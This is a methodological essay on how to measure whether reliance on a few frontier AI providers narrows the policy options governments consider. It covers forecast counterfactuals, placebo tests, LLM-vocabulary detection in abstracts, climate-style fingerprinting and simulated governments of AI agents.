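By August, the Cabinet Office had told Britain's business department to urgently assess what would happen to the economy and to security if British consumers and businesses lost access to the most advanced AI models. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a blog post by the software company Lumenova AI, cites the Financial Times for this and says the review should take a matter of weeks.

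An estimate of that kind could affect policy directly. Suppose a new tax on technology companies would raise £1 billion, and officials think there is a 5% chance that Washington would respond by cutting off access to AI. If the cut-off would cost £40 billion, the expected cost is £2 billion, and the tax looks like a bad idea. If it would cost £10 billion, the expected cost is £500 million, and the tax looks worthwhile. The cost of losing AI is not itself a narrowing of policy choice, but it belongs in a study of policy space because a lower estimate might lead officials to reconsider a tax they had ruled out.

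The scope of the British review also suggests measuring exposure by how much a country's economy relies on AI, not just its government. The review concerned consumers and businesses, and a finance minister may worry more about banks and factories losing AI than about her own officials losing it. So a government that hardly used AI itself could still avoid policies for fear of a cut-off. Researchers who ranked governments only by how much their ministries used AI would underestimate its exposure. They might then find no link between reliance and dropped policies, and wrongly conclude that fear played no part.

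If several governments produced such estimates by a common method, researchers could see whether governments with more to lose avoided more policies. The estimates would have to predate the policy decisions, because a minister who had already decided to drop a tax would have a reason to favor a high estimate.

### Looking for the policies that governments dropped

One British episode looks more like an anticipated reaction. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). If Burnham had wanted to target these companies and the diplomats' promise ruled it out, the government would have given up a policy before Parliament could vote on it. But he may never have wanted to. Britain also had other reasons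 to avoid a quarrel with Washington, such as tariffs, so the June cut-off may have played no part in the diplomats' reassurances.

Later events suggest the opposite. In September, reports emerged that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get to test new ones from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from such testing. At the time, the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and call for international regulation, according to Butcher (2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*), who cites reports in The Telegraph. Two losses of access within four months had evidently not deterred it from proposing rules for AI.

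That is some evidence against the idea that governments stay silent for fear of being cut off, but its strength depends on when ministers drafted the call for regulation. If they drafted it while the White House was still blocking the tests, they were prepared to risk more trouble. If they waited until the block was about to end, fear may have delayed them. Dated drafts would show which happened, and the officials who wrote them could say whether anyone had raised the risk of losing access.

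Researchers could do the same for the June order in several countries. They could list the policies under discussion in May that Washington would probably dislike, such as taxes on American technology companies, and count how many were still under discussion in the autumn. A second list, of policies Washington had no reason to care about, such as school meals, would show how many proposals governments normally drop over a few months. If the first list shrank much faster, fear of American retaliation would be a reasonable explanation. To link that fear to AI, researchers would need memos or interviews in which officials mentioned AI, because a tariff threat in the same months could produce the same difference.

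Researchers cannot use the return of access to complete this design, as they can for the ministry's tax reforms. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but governments still knew that Washington could take it away. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper that treats the June order as proof that the US government can withdraw AI models by decree. Fear that began in June could therefore last long after access returned, so researchers should not expect dropped policies to reappear as soon as the service does.

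Such fear can also push governments towards other suppliers. After the revelations about PRISM, an American surveillance programme, other countries looked for alternatives to American technology, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a "European internet", according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. If only some governments now build or buy substitutes, countries will again differ in how much they rely on the same few providers, and researchers will have more to compare. The governments that diversify will probably be richer or more frightened, so researchers will need to know which policies those governments had dropped before they found another supplier.

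## Comparing the present with a forecast from the past

Researchers can compare a ministry with itself when it loses its AI system for a month. They can also compare a government with itself over a much longer period if they have records from before it used AI. They estimate the earlier trend in its number of policy options, extend that trend to the present, and treat any gap between the trend and what they now observe as the effect of AI. The extended trend is a forecast counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the cause, based only on data from before the cause.

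As a baseline, records from before AI have an advantage over a country that does not use AI today. That country still loses options because the rest of the world relies on AI, whereas hardly any government did in 2019. A forecast made then can therefore capture losses that cancel out when researchers compare countries with one another.

### Five years and a straight line

Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, show how to estimate the effect of a policy that reaches everybody and so leaves no control group. For governments and AI, their method would have four steps:

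1. Fit a line or curve to each government's option counts from before AI.
2. Extend it to a chosen date after AI arrived.
3. Subtract this forecast from the count observed on that date.
4. Average the differences over all governments.

The estimate is (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ), where yᵢ is the number of options government i now considers, ŷᵢ is the number forecast for it, and n is the number of governments.

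In the 40-option example, AI removed 10.5 options from the average government. Suppose that the average had already been falling before AI, from 34 to 33, 32, 31 and 30 over five years. A straight line through those figures forecasts 29 for the sixth year. If AI arrives in that year and researchers observe 18.5, the estimated effect is 18.5 − 29 = −10.5. (When every government has records for the same years, forecasting the average gives the same answer as averaging the forecasts.)

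This figure is the whole loss, including the seven options that every government lost through the world's reliance. Comparing countries would still give a loss of 3.5, so researchers who had both figures could subtract 3.5 from the whole loss to find the other seven.

The method doesn't need long records, because two earlier observations are enough to draw a straight line. The line's forecast for the next year is twice the last figure minus the one before it, so figures of 31 and then 30 give a forecast of 2 × 30 − 31 = 29.

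### Right on average

The forecasts for individual governments can be poor, as long as their errors cancel out. In this example, two forecasting methods predict how many options three governments would have considered without AI.

| Government | Without AI | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| B | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| C | 30 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 29 | 29 | 30 |

The second method is more accurate for governments A and B and no worse for C. But it is always one too high, so it would overstate the average loss by one option however many governments the researchers studied. The first method's errors cancel out. Most forecasters will accept a small bias to gain accuracy, which is the wrong choice here. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) describes a related problem with machine learning. Its method correctly detected effects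 and their direction when checked against six past experiments, but machine learning could bias the estimated size of those effects, especially in long-term evaluations that relied on historical data.

Whether a forecast is right on average depends mostly on how it handles the trend. Botosaru and colleagues simulated an outcome that rose by one unit per period. Repeating the last value gave an average error of 1.0, using the mean of all five earlier values gave 3.0, and fitting a straight line gave less than 0.01. Curves with one bend were about as good on average, but fitting them to all five values raised the standard error from 0.044 to 0.070. The researchers therefore recommend reporting results for several shapes. In the example of falling option counts, repeating the last value would give a forecast of 30 and a loss of 11.5, compared with 10.5 from the straight line.

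The method was also tried on 36 US states that adopted no-fault divorce between 1969 and 1985, using five years of data from before each state's law. It showed a small, statistically insignificant fall in women's suicide rates, in line with earlier studies with control groups. However, the states adopted their laws in different years, so a bad year for the whole country came before the law in some states and after it in others, and its effects would partly have averaged out. If governments all adopt AI at about the same time, a bad year would come at the same point for all of them, and its effects would not average out in this way.

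### Every county affected

In *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) tested forecasting when a policy affects every place. They simulated a policy in the 3,109 counties of the contiguous United States. In each of 200 runs, they assigned the policy to 200 randomly chosen counties and let its effects spill over into all the others, fading with distance but never reaching zero. The data covered five periods before the policy and one after it.

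The control-based estimate, a form of difference-in-differences, could not be computed because there was no clean control group. Two forecast-based estimates could be computed, and on average both overstated the true average effect on the 200 counties, which was 5.932 including spillovers between them. A machine-learning forecast was too high by 0.094, and the straight-line version of Botosaru and colleagues' method was too high by 0.065.

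Those small biases are averages over 200 simulated worlds, but researchers studying AI have only one world to observe. Estimates from single runs varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.571 for machine learning and 0.662 for the straight line. The true average effect across all 3,109 counties was 1.259, and the standard deviations of its estimates were 0.555 and 0.628, so a single study could easily have been wrong by half the effect.

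Thousands of counties did little to reduce this error, because most of it came from random shocks that hit every county in the same period. In another set of simulations, some counties were unaffected and the researchers knew which ones. Difference-in-differences then cancelled out the shared shocks, and the standard deviation for the effect on all counties was just 0.017.

The forecasts also depend on three conditions: nobody reacted to the policy before the baseline ended, the outcome would have kept behaving as before without the policy, and the earlier data contain enough information to predict it. Celli and colleagues designed their simulated counties to behave steadily, with shared shocks that averaged zero and no lasting break. They warn that such stability may be hard to sustain over long periods.

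Celli and colleagues then applied both difference-in-differences and forecasting to a real case. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Difference-in-differences, which assumed that blocks more than two away from the police were unaffected, found no significant change in car theft over the whole area. The forecasts implied that theft had risen by 0.029 cars per block in August and 0.022 in September, with more thefts than expected on the blocks further away. The researchers see this as a sign that thieves moved elsewhere.

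They may be right, and difference-in-differences would have missed thefts displaced to the supposedly unaffected blocks. But if car theft had risen throughout the city that August for some unrelated reason, researchers using the forecasts would have attributed the rise to the police. With only four observations from before the police arrived, researchers can't say much about how often theft rose that much without them.

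### A crisis in the same years

A worldwide fiscal crisis that removed four more options in the year AI arrived would inflate the estimate, like the recession in the panel regression example. The average would fall to 14.5 against a forecast of 29, and researchers would attribute the whole shortfall of 14.5 to AI.

Cerqua (2026), in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons*, notes that an unexpected shock cancels out if it affects all units equally and researchers also observe untreated ones. If there are no untreated governments to observe, the shock stays in the estimate. Botosaru and colleagues assume that no unforecastable shock hits everyone between the start of the policy and the measurement.

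That assumption is hard to defend for the 2020s. Governments have dealt with a pandemic, a steep rise in inflation and interest rates, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and new American tariffs. Some of these events widened the range of policies governments would consider. In 2020, for example, many paid the wages of private-sector workers, which few had contemplated a year earlier. If the baseline includes the pandemic years, the forecast may be too high, and a return to normal could look like a loss caused by AI. Ending the baseline in 2019 avoids this but puts every later shock in the forecast period.

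Botosaru and colleagues sketch a way to correct for a shared shock, using a second outcome that the shock affects but the policy does not. For a fiscal crisis, this might be the interest rate on government debt. If governments in earlier crises lost two options for each percentage point that rates rose, and rates have now risen by two points, researchers would attribute the loss of four options to the crisis. Subtracting those four from 14.5 leaves the correct 10.5.

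This correction would work only if AI didn't itself affect interest rates, and it might, for instance by changing how investors trade bonds. Researchers would also need data from earlier crises to estimate how the number of policy options changes with interest rates. Checking which options disappeared could help somewhat in separating the effects of AI from those of a fiscal crisis, which should mostly remove expensive options.

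### No first day

A forecast has to start from the last year before governments used AI, but they adopted it gradually. Some officials may have changed how they worked well before 2024, when AI-written text became visible in the documents that Atkinson and O'Bryan studied.

Setting the start of AI's influence too late leads to an underestimate of its effect. Suppose AI had removed two options in the fifth year of the example, so that the baseline runs 34, 33, 32, 31, 28. The fitted line is steeper and gives a forecast of 27.4 for the sixth year. The estimated loss is 8.9 options instead of 10.5, because the fitted line includes some of AI's early effect in the old trend.

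Botosaru and colleagues suggest ending the baseline at a date when it is reasonable to assume nobody had begun to react. If researchers drop the fifth year, the first four figures again forecast 29 for the sixth. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) takes a similar precaution with academic abstracts. It compares 2000 to 2022, the period before AI, with 2024 and 2025, the period after, and leaves out 2023.

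Ending the baseline earlier makes the forecast longer and less certain. Suppose the average option count differs from its trend by one option in a typical year, at random. The typical error of a line fitted to five years is then about 1.4 options one year ahead, 2.5 options five years ahead and nearly 4 options ten years ahead. These figures assume that the trend continues. If governments would have lost half an option a year without the AI systems, instead of one, a ten-year forecast would be five options too low, and researchers would miss nearly half of a loss of 10.5. The same line forecasts that governments will consider no options 30 years after the baseline ends.

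Slow effects, such as a gradual loss of skilled staff, are the hardest to measure by comparing the present with a past forecast, because the forecast could be off by several policy options before those effects appear.

Researchers can check how wrong their forecasts tend to be by pretending that AI arrived earlier than it did. With records going back to 1990, they could forecast 2005 from the 1990s, then 2010 from the years before 2005, and so on. The estimated effect of this imaginary AI should be near zero each time. If the forecasts had never been wrong by more than three options, even across the financial crisis of 2008, a loss of 10.5 options would be hard to attribute to an ordinary bad decade. Cerqua recommends such placebo tests but points out that passing them does not guarantee that the method works after the real start date. For example, a pandemic could cause large errors in a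 method that had forecast well for 30 years.

### One abstract in five

Researchers have already used forecasts based on data from before AI to detect its effect on academic writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) uses a simple rule to forecast the share of abstracts containing a given word from the shares three years and two years earlier. If the share rose between those years, the rule extends the rise for two more years, and if it fell, the rule keeps the later figure. Any use above the forecast counts as excess.

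Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied a version of this method to 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. A verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, 16.1 percentage points more than the 5.3% expected from the trend before 2023. In placebo tests that forecast one to four years ahead on years before ChatGPT, Lee's single-word measure produced false excesses of only 0.1 to 2.2 points.

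Inflation and war are unlikely to make Korean scholars use one verb four times as often, so there are few plausible explanations other than AI. A fall in the number of housing policies that governments consider could have many other causes. Lee also had tens of thousands of abstracts a year and found an effect several times larger than the placebo errors. AI's effect on policy space might be just as large relative to the forecast errors, but nobody has the records needed to check.

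The same study shows why it is hard to choose a start date. The English abstracts of these Korean articles showed excess AI vocabulary in 2023, but the Korean abstracts showed none until late 2024. If AI can begin to affect two abstracts of the same article a year apart, a single date is unlikely to suit both tax policy and housing policy in 200 countries.

The forecasting rule also has to suit the question. A rule that never extends a fall is cautious when researchers are looking for words that became more common. But the option counts in the example are falling, so that rule would keep the fourth year's figure and forecast 31 for the sixth year. The estimated loss would be 12.5 options, two more than AI actually removed.

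### When AI writes the evidence

Researchers would probably count options by reading policy papers. If AI drafts those papers, the count can change even when the range of policies under consideration does not. An official in 2019 might have listed three options and mentioned three more in passing. Her successor's AI system might list all six under separate headings, or split one rent subsidy into three versions. A researcher who counted headings would find that choice had doubled, although the ministry was considering the same policies.

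Lee found that the verb meaning "suggest" became more common, while one meaning "look into" fell to about a quarter of its expected frequency. Anyone who counted policy options by searching for proposals that officials had "looked into" would find a steep fall and might mistake it for narrowing. Topics can change along with style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13% of the 71,993 words it examined had changed significantly in frequency in scientific texts since ChatGPT. It attributes the stylistic part of the shift to AI but also finds a shift in topics.

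Changes in the mix or format of documents can also distort a measure. Lee found that changes in the mix of journals, and section headings inside abstracts, could make a word seem 30 times as common as expected in a year before ChatGPT existed. In government, a new memo template with a box for "options considered" could cause a similar distortion. A placebo test would detect the template's effect if the template was introduced before AI, but not if both were introduced at the same time.

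Researchers also cannot safely leave the counting to AI. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a large replication study, found that using AI to label texts led to incorrect statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. The study looked at errors in general, but the worst errors for a comparison over time are those that differ between old and new texts. Suppose an AI finds every option in AI-drafted memos but only 90% of those in older memos, where the options appear inside long paragraphs written by officials. If the true number of options falls from 30 to 20, the AI records a fall from 27 to 20 and misses three of the ten lost options.

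Errors may also change when researchers switch to a new coding model or officials switch to a new drafting model. Lee found that the words typical of AI changed between 2025 and 2026 as new generations of models appeared, and that English words typical of the 2024 models became less common in 2026. A detector built around the 2024 words could show AI use falling when officials had only switched to newer systems.

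A fixed list of options would make the count less sensitive to style. For each of 40 housing policies, coders would record whether a paper treats it as something the government could do, regardless of how many headings or words the paper uses. The list should include policies from both old and new papers. If it came only from papers written before AI, the count could show options disappearing but not new ones replacing them, so a country whose papers dropped five policies and added five others would appear to have lost five.

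Researchers also need the old papers, preferably including early drafts, because a published plan rarely includes the options that officials rejected in the first week. Britain normally transfers government files to its National Archives after about 20 years, so many drafts from 2021 may stay closed until the early 2040s. A ministry could give researchers access sooner, or at least keep the drafts and record which staff wrote them. Better forecasting or coding cannot replace pre-AI drafts that a ministry has deleted.

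The same people should then code old and new papers in random order, without knowing the dates. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing* took this precaution when it sorted words into style and content, hiding the year in which each word had stood out. The dates of policy papers are harder to hide, because a minister's name, an interest rate or the prose itself can reveal the year. Coders' standards may also change. Yakura and colleagues, whom Lee cites, found that words favoured by ChatGPT became more common in people's unscripted speech, so coders in 2030 may find AI's way of setting out options more natural than a civil servant's from 2015. Coding everything within the same few months would at least apply one standard to both periods.

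Reading every memo from 200 governments would take too long, but human coders could check a random sample from each period and measure how many options the AI coder misses. If the AI coder finds 90% of the options in old papers and all of them in new ones, researchers can divide the old count of 27 by 0.9 to get a corrected count of 30.

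## Testing for a common cause by the pattern it should leave

Governments might consider ten fewer housing policies than a forecast from old records predicted, but AI, a fiscal crisis or both could have removed them. To tell these causes apart, researchers can look at which policies are missing. A fiscal crisis should mostly remove expensive policies, while a ministry that relies on AI and has lost its experts should drop complicated ones, whatever they cost. A fingerprint is a pattern that one cause should produce and its rivals should not. This test compares policies rather than countries, so it could reveal a loss that every government shares.

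Political scientists were arguing about how to study shared constraints before anyone applied the question to AI.

### Why every government rescued its banks

Culpepper's *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) describes structural power as mutual dependencies that favour some companies and states but not others. He wants theories of it to "specify the sources of variation in structural power" (quoted by Kalaitzake) and show how that variation explains different outcomes. One of his examples is the bank bailouts after the 2008 financial crisis. He writes in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* that countries with larger financial sectors paid for larger bailouts relative to their economies. But the biggest banks in the American market earned most of their money there, so they also depended on the American government.

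Kalaitzake replies that such research explains fairly small differences and neglects what the bailouts had in common. Governments everywhere thought they had to rescue their banks, often did so against public opposition, and almost always protected the banks' creditors from losses. Later attempts to reform finance were weakened or abandoned in country after country. A researcher could explain every difference between the British and American bailouts and still not know why both governments protected creditors. Kalaitzake recommends "explanation through commonalities" for questions like this.

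He bases this on a distinction between limits and selections. Limits reduce all conceivable policies to the few that a government treats as feasible, and selections are the government's choices among those few. A finance minister who compares three tax rates on bank profits and picks the middle one after heavy lobbying is making a selection. If nobody in the ministry suggests taking the banks into public ownership, a limit may be the reason. Kalaitzake quotes the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that business owners overestimated how much they had to fight, because they were fighting "on the edge of a battlefield most of which they long ago captured".

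Policy space is a matter of limits, so a record of how every parliament voted on AI regulation would show only selections.

### A theory that fits every outcome

The claim that a limit applies everywhere is hard to disprove. Take the claim that AI providers restrict what every government can do. If a government rejects a tax on the providers, the claim seems right. If it passes the tax, a defender can say that the tax was too small to matter and so fell within the limits. Kalaitzake's theory has some of this flexibility, since it allows finance to lose individual battles while the limits hold. Culpepper called such limits "hard to falsify with the techniques currently available to political scientists". He preferred to study policies that officials had openly considered and then dropped because of what business might do, since those leave a record.

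Young (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis*, objects that researchers often call a firm powerful because it is large or central to the economy. Young calls that "structural prominence" and reserves the word "power" for cases with evidence of an effect on policy. By this standard, an AI company that serves 150 governments is prominent, but we can't know whether it is powerful without evidence that a government gave up a policy because of it.

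Governments can discover a limit on policy by crossing it. In 1981 the French president, François Mitterrand, nationalised companies, taxed wealth and raised wages, and investors withdrew so much money that he had to retreat. Kalaitzake contrasts this with Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, which turned to austerity in 2009 and 2010 although their borrowing costs were at historic lows. He suspects their governments misjudged the danger or used it as an excuse. If one government taxed AI providers and kept its service, others might realise they had been too cautious. But this test requires a government willing to risk losing the service.

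Kalaitzake's argument also uses more variation than its name suggests, because the limits he describes are common to many countries but have changed over time. He contrasts recent decades with the post-war period, when controls on moving money abroad made it harder for investors to threaten governments. The equivalent test for AI would compare the present with the years before governments used it, but crises that arrived in the same years as AI could also explain a narrowing. A theory of a common cause therefore needs to predict something more specific than "fewer options", so that evidence can show whether it is wrong.

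### One Earth and no control

Climate scientists have the same problem in an extreme form, because greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere and there is no second Earth without them. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) explains that observations can test whether the climate has changed, but attributing the change to a cause is much harder and requires comparison with simulations.

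Klaus Hasselmann developed the standard method, optimal fingerprinting, and set out a version that covers changes over both space and time in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (1993). As scientists now use it, it has three main steps:

1. Simulate the climate with one cause at a time, to find the pattern of warming and cooling that each should produce.
2. Simulate the climate with none of these causes, to find out how much it varies by itself. These simulations are called control runs.
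3. Find the combination of patterns that best matches the observed temperatures.

The third step is a regression:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

Y is the list of observed temperatures across places and years. X₁ might be the pattern predicted for human causes and X₂ the pattern for natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. ε is the climate's own variability. Each β is the factor that scales a predicted pattern to fit the observations. A β of zero means no sign of the cause, and a β of one means an effect as large as predicted.

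Scientists say they have detected a cause if the whole confidence interval for its β is above zero. Attribution also requires the interval to include one, which means the effect is consistent with the predicted size. An interval from 0.8 to 1.2 passes both tests. An interval from 0.3 to 0.6 passes only the first, because the pattern is there but weaker than predicted.

The method is "optimal" because it gives less weight to noisy data. Suppose the models predict equal warming in two regions whose natural temperature changes are unrelated. If the second region's temperature variance is four times as large, its readings get a quarter of the weight.

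Hasselmann also explains why scientists need to specify the pattern in advance. Without a prediction, they can only test whether the climate record as a whole looks unusual, and random variation in thousands of readings can hide a signal that would be obvious to someone who knew which pattern to look for. Policy researchers would also risk finding a false signal, because if they searched hundreds of policies in 200 countries for any pattern at all, they would probably find one by chance.

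A single pattern is often not enough to tell possible causes apart. In *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis of greenhouse gas*, Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues (1997) first compared 30 years of temperatures with one predicted pattern and found a clear change. But they got much the same result whether or not the prediction included sulphate aerosols, tiny particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight, because the rise in average temperature dominated both predictions. When they used two patterns at once, they found that 50 years of summer temperatures fitted greenhouse gases combined with aerosols, but not greenhouse gases alone. Changes in the sun alone did not fit the trend from 1943 to 1992 either, though the evidence for this was weaker.

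*Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) applied a newer version of the method to temperatures from 1951 to 2020. It detected human influence in all eight regions, which ranged from the whole globe to eastern North America. The size of the effect did not always match the predictions. The models predicted too little warming for the globe, where the interval was entirely above one, and too much for western North America, where it was entirely below one.

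They also checked when scientists with today's data and models could first have detected human influence. Using the four decades of temperatures from 1951 to the first report of the UN's climate panel in 1990, their method detected it but an established alternative did not. Both methods detected it when the data ran to the panel's second report or later.

### McKitrick's objections

Much of this work builds on *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting* (Allen and Tett, 1999). In 2021 McKitrick argued that Allen and Tett's statistics were unsound, and Chen, Chen and Mu (2022) reviewed his criticism. He objected that Allen and Tett left out a necessary condition, that the noise must be unrelated to the predicted patterns. This condition fails if scientists overlook a cause that rises and falls with one on their list, because the regression then attributes the overlooked cause's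 effect to the listed one. He also objected that the noise is estimated from climate models, which may vary more or less than the real climate does. Allen and Tett's check for this compares what the regression leaves unexplained with the simulated noise, but McKitrick thought it was too vaguely defined to be informative.

Chen and colleagues think that Allen and Tett took the missing condition for granted. They also think the method withstands much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and reproduce the real noise. If the runs are independent but get the noise wrong, the estimates are still right on average but less precise than they could be. Chen and colleagues consider the check valid too, though they suspect that another test would detect errors better.

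An estimate that is right on average can still have a misleading confidence interval. Sippel (2021) points out that the observed warming is only about twice the typical natural fluctuation in some of the most variable climate models, so confidence in attribution depends partly on which models are right. Li and Li (2026) report in *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* that older versions of the method often understate uncertainty. In their analysis of eight regions, the four largest, including the globe, failed a noise check similar to Allen and Tett's.

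None of this has overturned the main result. Li, Wang and colleagues reaffirmed the human effect on global warming with a revised method in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations*. But climate scientists have had decades to correct their estimates of noise and argue about which causes to include, and anyone who tried the method on governments would have to start both tasks.

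### What each cause should remove

The list of possible causes of a narrower policy space should include the three ways AI might narrow choice and at least one cause unrelated to AI. Each would leave a different pattern.

| Suspected cause | Options that should disappear | How the loss should vary | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing supply | Those that would hurt AI providers or anger their governments | Smaller where a government has a substitute | Harmless options disappear just as often |
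| Shared advice | Those the models rarely suggest, in unrelated fields as well | Changes when new model versions come out | The models readily suggest the missing options |
| Lost skill | Those that are hard to design or administer | Grows as experienced staff leave | Simple options disappear just as often |
| Shared outside problem, such as a fiscal crisis | Those the problem makes harder, such as expensive ones | Rises and falls with the problem's severity | The loss does not follow the problem's severity |

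To test whether fear of offending a provider is the cause, researchers would need to rank policies by how much officials thought each would offend it, rightly or wrongly. The prediction about substitutes may not hold when researchers simply compare governments that have a substitute with those that don't, because the most frightened governments may be the first to pay for a second supplier. Farrell (2015), in *Structuring power*, argues that exit options, the alternatives that let one side walk away, result from political struggles. Researchers would therefore also have to check whether policy options came back after a government gained a substitute.

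Shared advice is the easiest of the four to turn into a precise prediction, because researchers can query the model themselves. They could send it the kind of request that housing officials send, repeat it a thousand times, and count how often each of 40 policies appears. If rent subsidies appear 900 times and a land tax twice, shared advice should make the land tax disappear from countries' papers long before the subsidies. Each new version of the model allows another test. If the land tax appears often in the new version's answers, it should return to many countries' papers within months, and a policy that rarely appears in those answers should fade. Suppliers retire old models, so somebody would have to record the answers while each version is still in use.

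If the cause is lost skill, a ministry could lose the ability to run a rent tribunal years before anyone proposed one and discovered the problem. Staff records would help date the loss, because it should follow the departure of people who had done the work.

### Ten missing housing policies

Suppose 40 housing policies fall into four equal groups, based on whether they are cheap or expensive and simple or hard to administer. Over ten years, every government stops considering the same ten policies. During that time, governments come to rely on AI, and there is a worldwide fiscal crisis. Comparing countries can't identify the cause, because all of them lose the same ten policies.

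Researchers start with fear. Two of the 40 policies would hurt AI companies. One bans software that recommends rents to landlords, and the other gives new homes priority over data centres for land and electricity. Every government still considers both, so fear of the providers probably did not remove the ten. (It might still have removed a technology tax, which is not a housing policy.)

They then test shared advice, which also looks unlikely to be the cause. Recorded answers from the models in use at the time include nine of the ten missing policies, and governments' options for fisheries and school meals have not narrowed.

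The remaining possible causes are lost skill and the fiscal crisis. Researchers predict the effect of lost skill from ministries that lost many experts before AI, for instance during hiring freezes. Those ministries typically dropped four of the ten policies in each hard-to-administer group. In earlier fiscal crises, governments dropped three of the ten policies in each expensive group.

| Kind of policy | Predicted for lost skill | Predicted for the crisis | Actually lost |
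|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and simple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive and simple | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheap and hard to administer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Expensive and hard to administer | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The pattern of losses helps distinguish the two causes. The total of ten does not, because either cause could produce it if its effect were somewhat larger than predicted. The losses fit exactly if the crisis had its full predicted effect (β = 1) and lost skill had half of its predicted effect (β = 0.5). In the last row, for example, 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. The crisis then accounts for six of the missing policies and lost skill for four. If the staff left because of AI, researchers have found a loss that no comparison between countries would have shown.

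They could still be wrong. Hegerl and colleagues warn that an incorrect pattern can lead scientists to blame the wrong cause, though it normally doesn't produce a false detection of climate change. In this example, the new crisis, unlike earlier ones, might have forced ministries to dismiss experts. Its true pattern could then be 0, 3, 2 and 5, which matches the losses without any contribution from AI.

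The last row of the table of causes suggests that researchers could find out by seeing which policies return if the crisis becomes half as severe. If the crisis caused all ten losses, and ministries rehire as quickly as they dismissed people, half the losses in each group should disappear, and only one of the two cheap but hard-to-administer policies should still be missing. If AI caused four of the losses, both should still be missing. But ministries rarely rehire that quickly, so researchers would also want to know why each expert left.

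A fingerprint can't reveal an effect that is the same for every kind of policy, much as comparisons between countries can't reveal an effect that is the same in every country. If AI also removed one policy from each of the four groups, the losses would be 1, 4, 3 and 6. Because the extra loss is the same in each group, it doesn't help distinguish AI from other possible causes, such as a general loss of political ambition.

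### No physics of ministries

Climate scientists can predict patterns because their models are based on physics, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and have been tested against many kinds of observation. Nobody has a tested model that predicts policy space. The figures of four and three in the example came from imaginary records of earlier staff losses and crises, and real records may be too thin to provide such figures. Without a predicted size, a β of one has no meaning. Researchers could still test whether complicated policies disappeared more often than simple ones, but not whether AI had removed as many as a model would predict.

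The noise is also much harder to estimate for policy than for climate. For their eight regions, Li and Li used 181 stretches of 70 years from the control runs of 29 climate models, a total of 12,670 simulated years. Researchers with a ministry's complete files from 1950 to 2019 would have only one 70-year stretch, and the world changed for many other reasons in that time.

Fingerprinting also assumes that the effects of different causes add up. Hegerl and colleagues thought this acceptable for greenhouse gases and aerosols. The assumption is less plausible for policies, because a government can drop each one only once. If fear alone would remove policies A, B and C, and lost skill alone would remove C and D, the two together would remove four policies, not five. The causes may also strengthen each other. A ministry that can no longer do its own analysis has more to lose from a cut-off, so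 lost skill could make it more fearful.

A rougher version of the method is still worth trying. Researchers could publish their table of predictions before opening the files, then check only which kinds of policy had disappeared and when. This would partly answer Culpepper's objection, because if simple policies had vanished as often as complicated ones, lost skill would not explain the worldwide narrowing.

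### Governments made of AI agents

Simulated governments might seem to offer the missing control runs. Researchers could have AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, play ministers, economists and civil servants in 200 countries. The researchers could run the simulation a thousand times with one shared AI adviser and a thousand times without it, then compare the policies the agents consider in each case.

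An agent playing an official without AI is still an AI model, so the control run contains the cause the researchers are trying to study. Suppose real officials would think of six housing options, and the model generates only five. The simulated ministry then considers five options with or without an AI adviser, and the researchers find no difference, although AI has removed an option. Using several companies' models as officials would help only if those models left out different options, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

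Simulated governments would probably also vary too little, since Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses were more alike than people's. Researchers who estimated noise from 200 similar agents would underestimate how much real governments differ for ordinary reasons, and might mistake a normal change for an effect of AI.

Fear may be easier to simulate than advice, because it depends less on which policies the model suggests. Researchers could tell the agents which policies a provider dislikes and how likely a cut-off is, then count how many simulated governments drop a tax after seeing a neighbour lose access. But the agents might be more timid or reckless than real ministers. The simulation would help to work out what a theory of fear implies, as the 40-option example does for shared reliance, but it would not show that real governments behave that way.

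Before relying on such simulations for more than this, researchers would have to test them against real decisions. Famous cases are unsuitable because the model's training data already includes the outcome, such as what the investors did under Mitterrand. Newly opened archives would be better. When a government releases files from 20 years earlier, researchers could give the agents only what officials knew at the time, ask them for options, and compare their lists with the previously unpublished drafts. For some years yet, those drafts will come from ministries that did not use AI, which is the kind of ministry a control run has to imitate. If the agents kept missing options that the officials had written down, researchers would know roughly what their control run left out, though they could not be sure that officials in 2030 would have thought of the same options.

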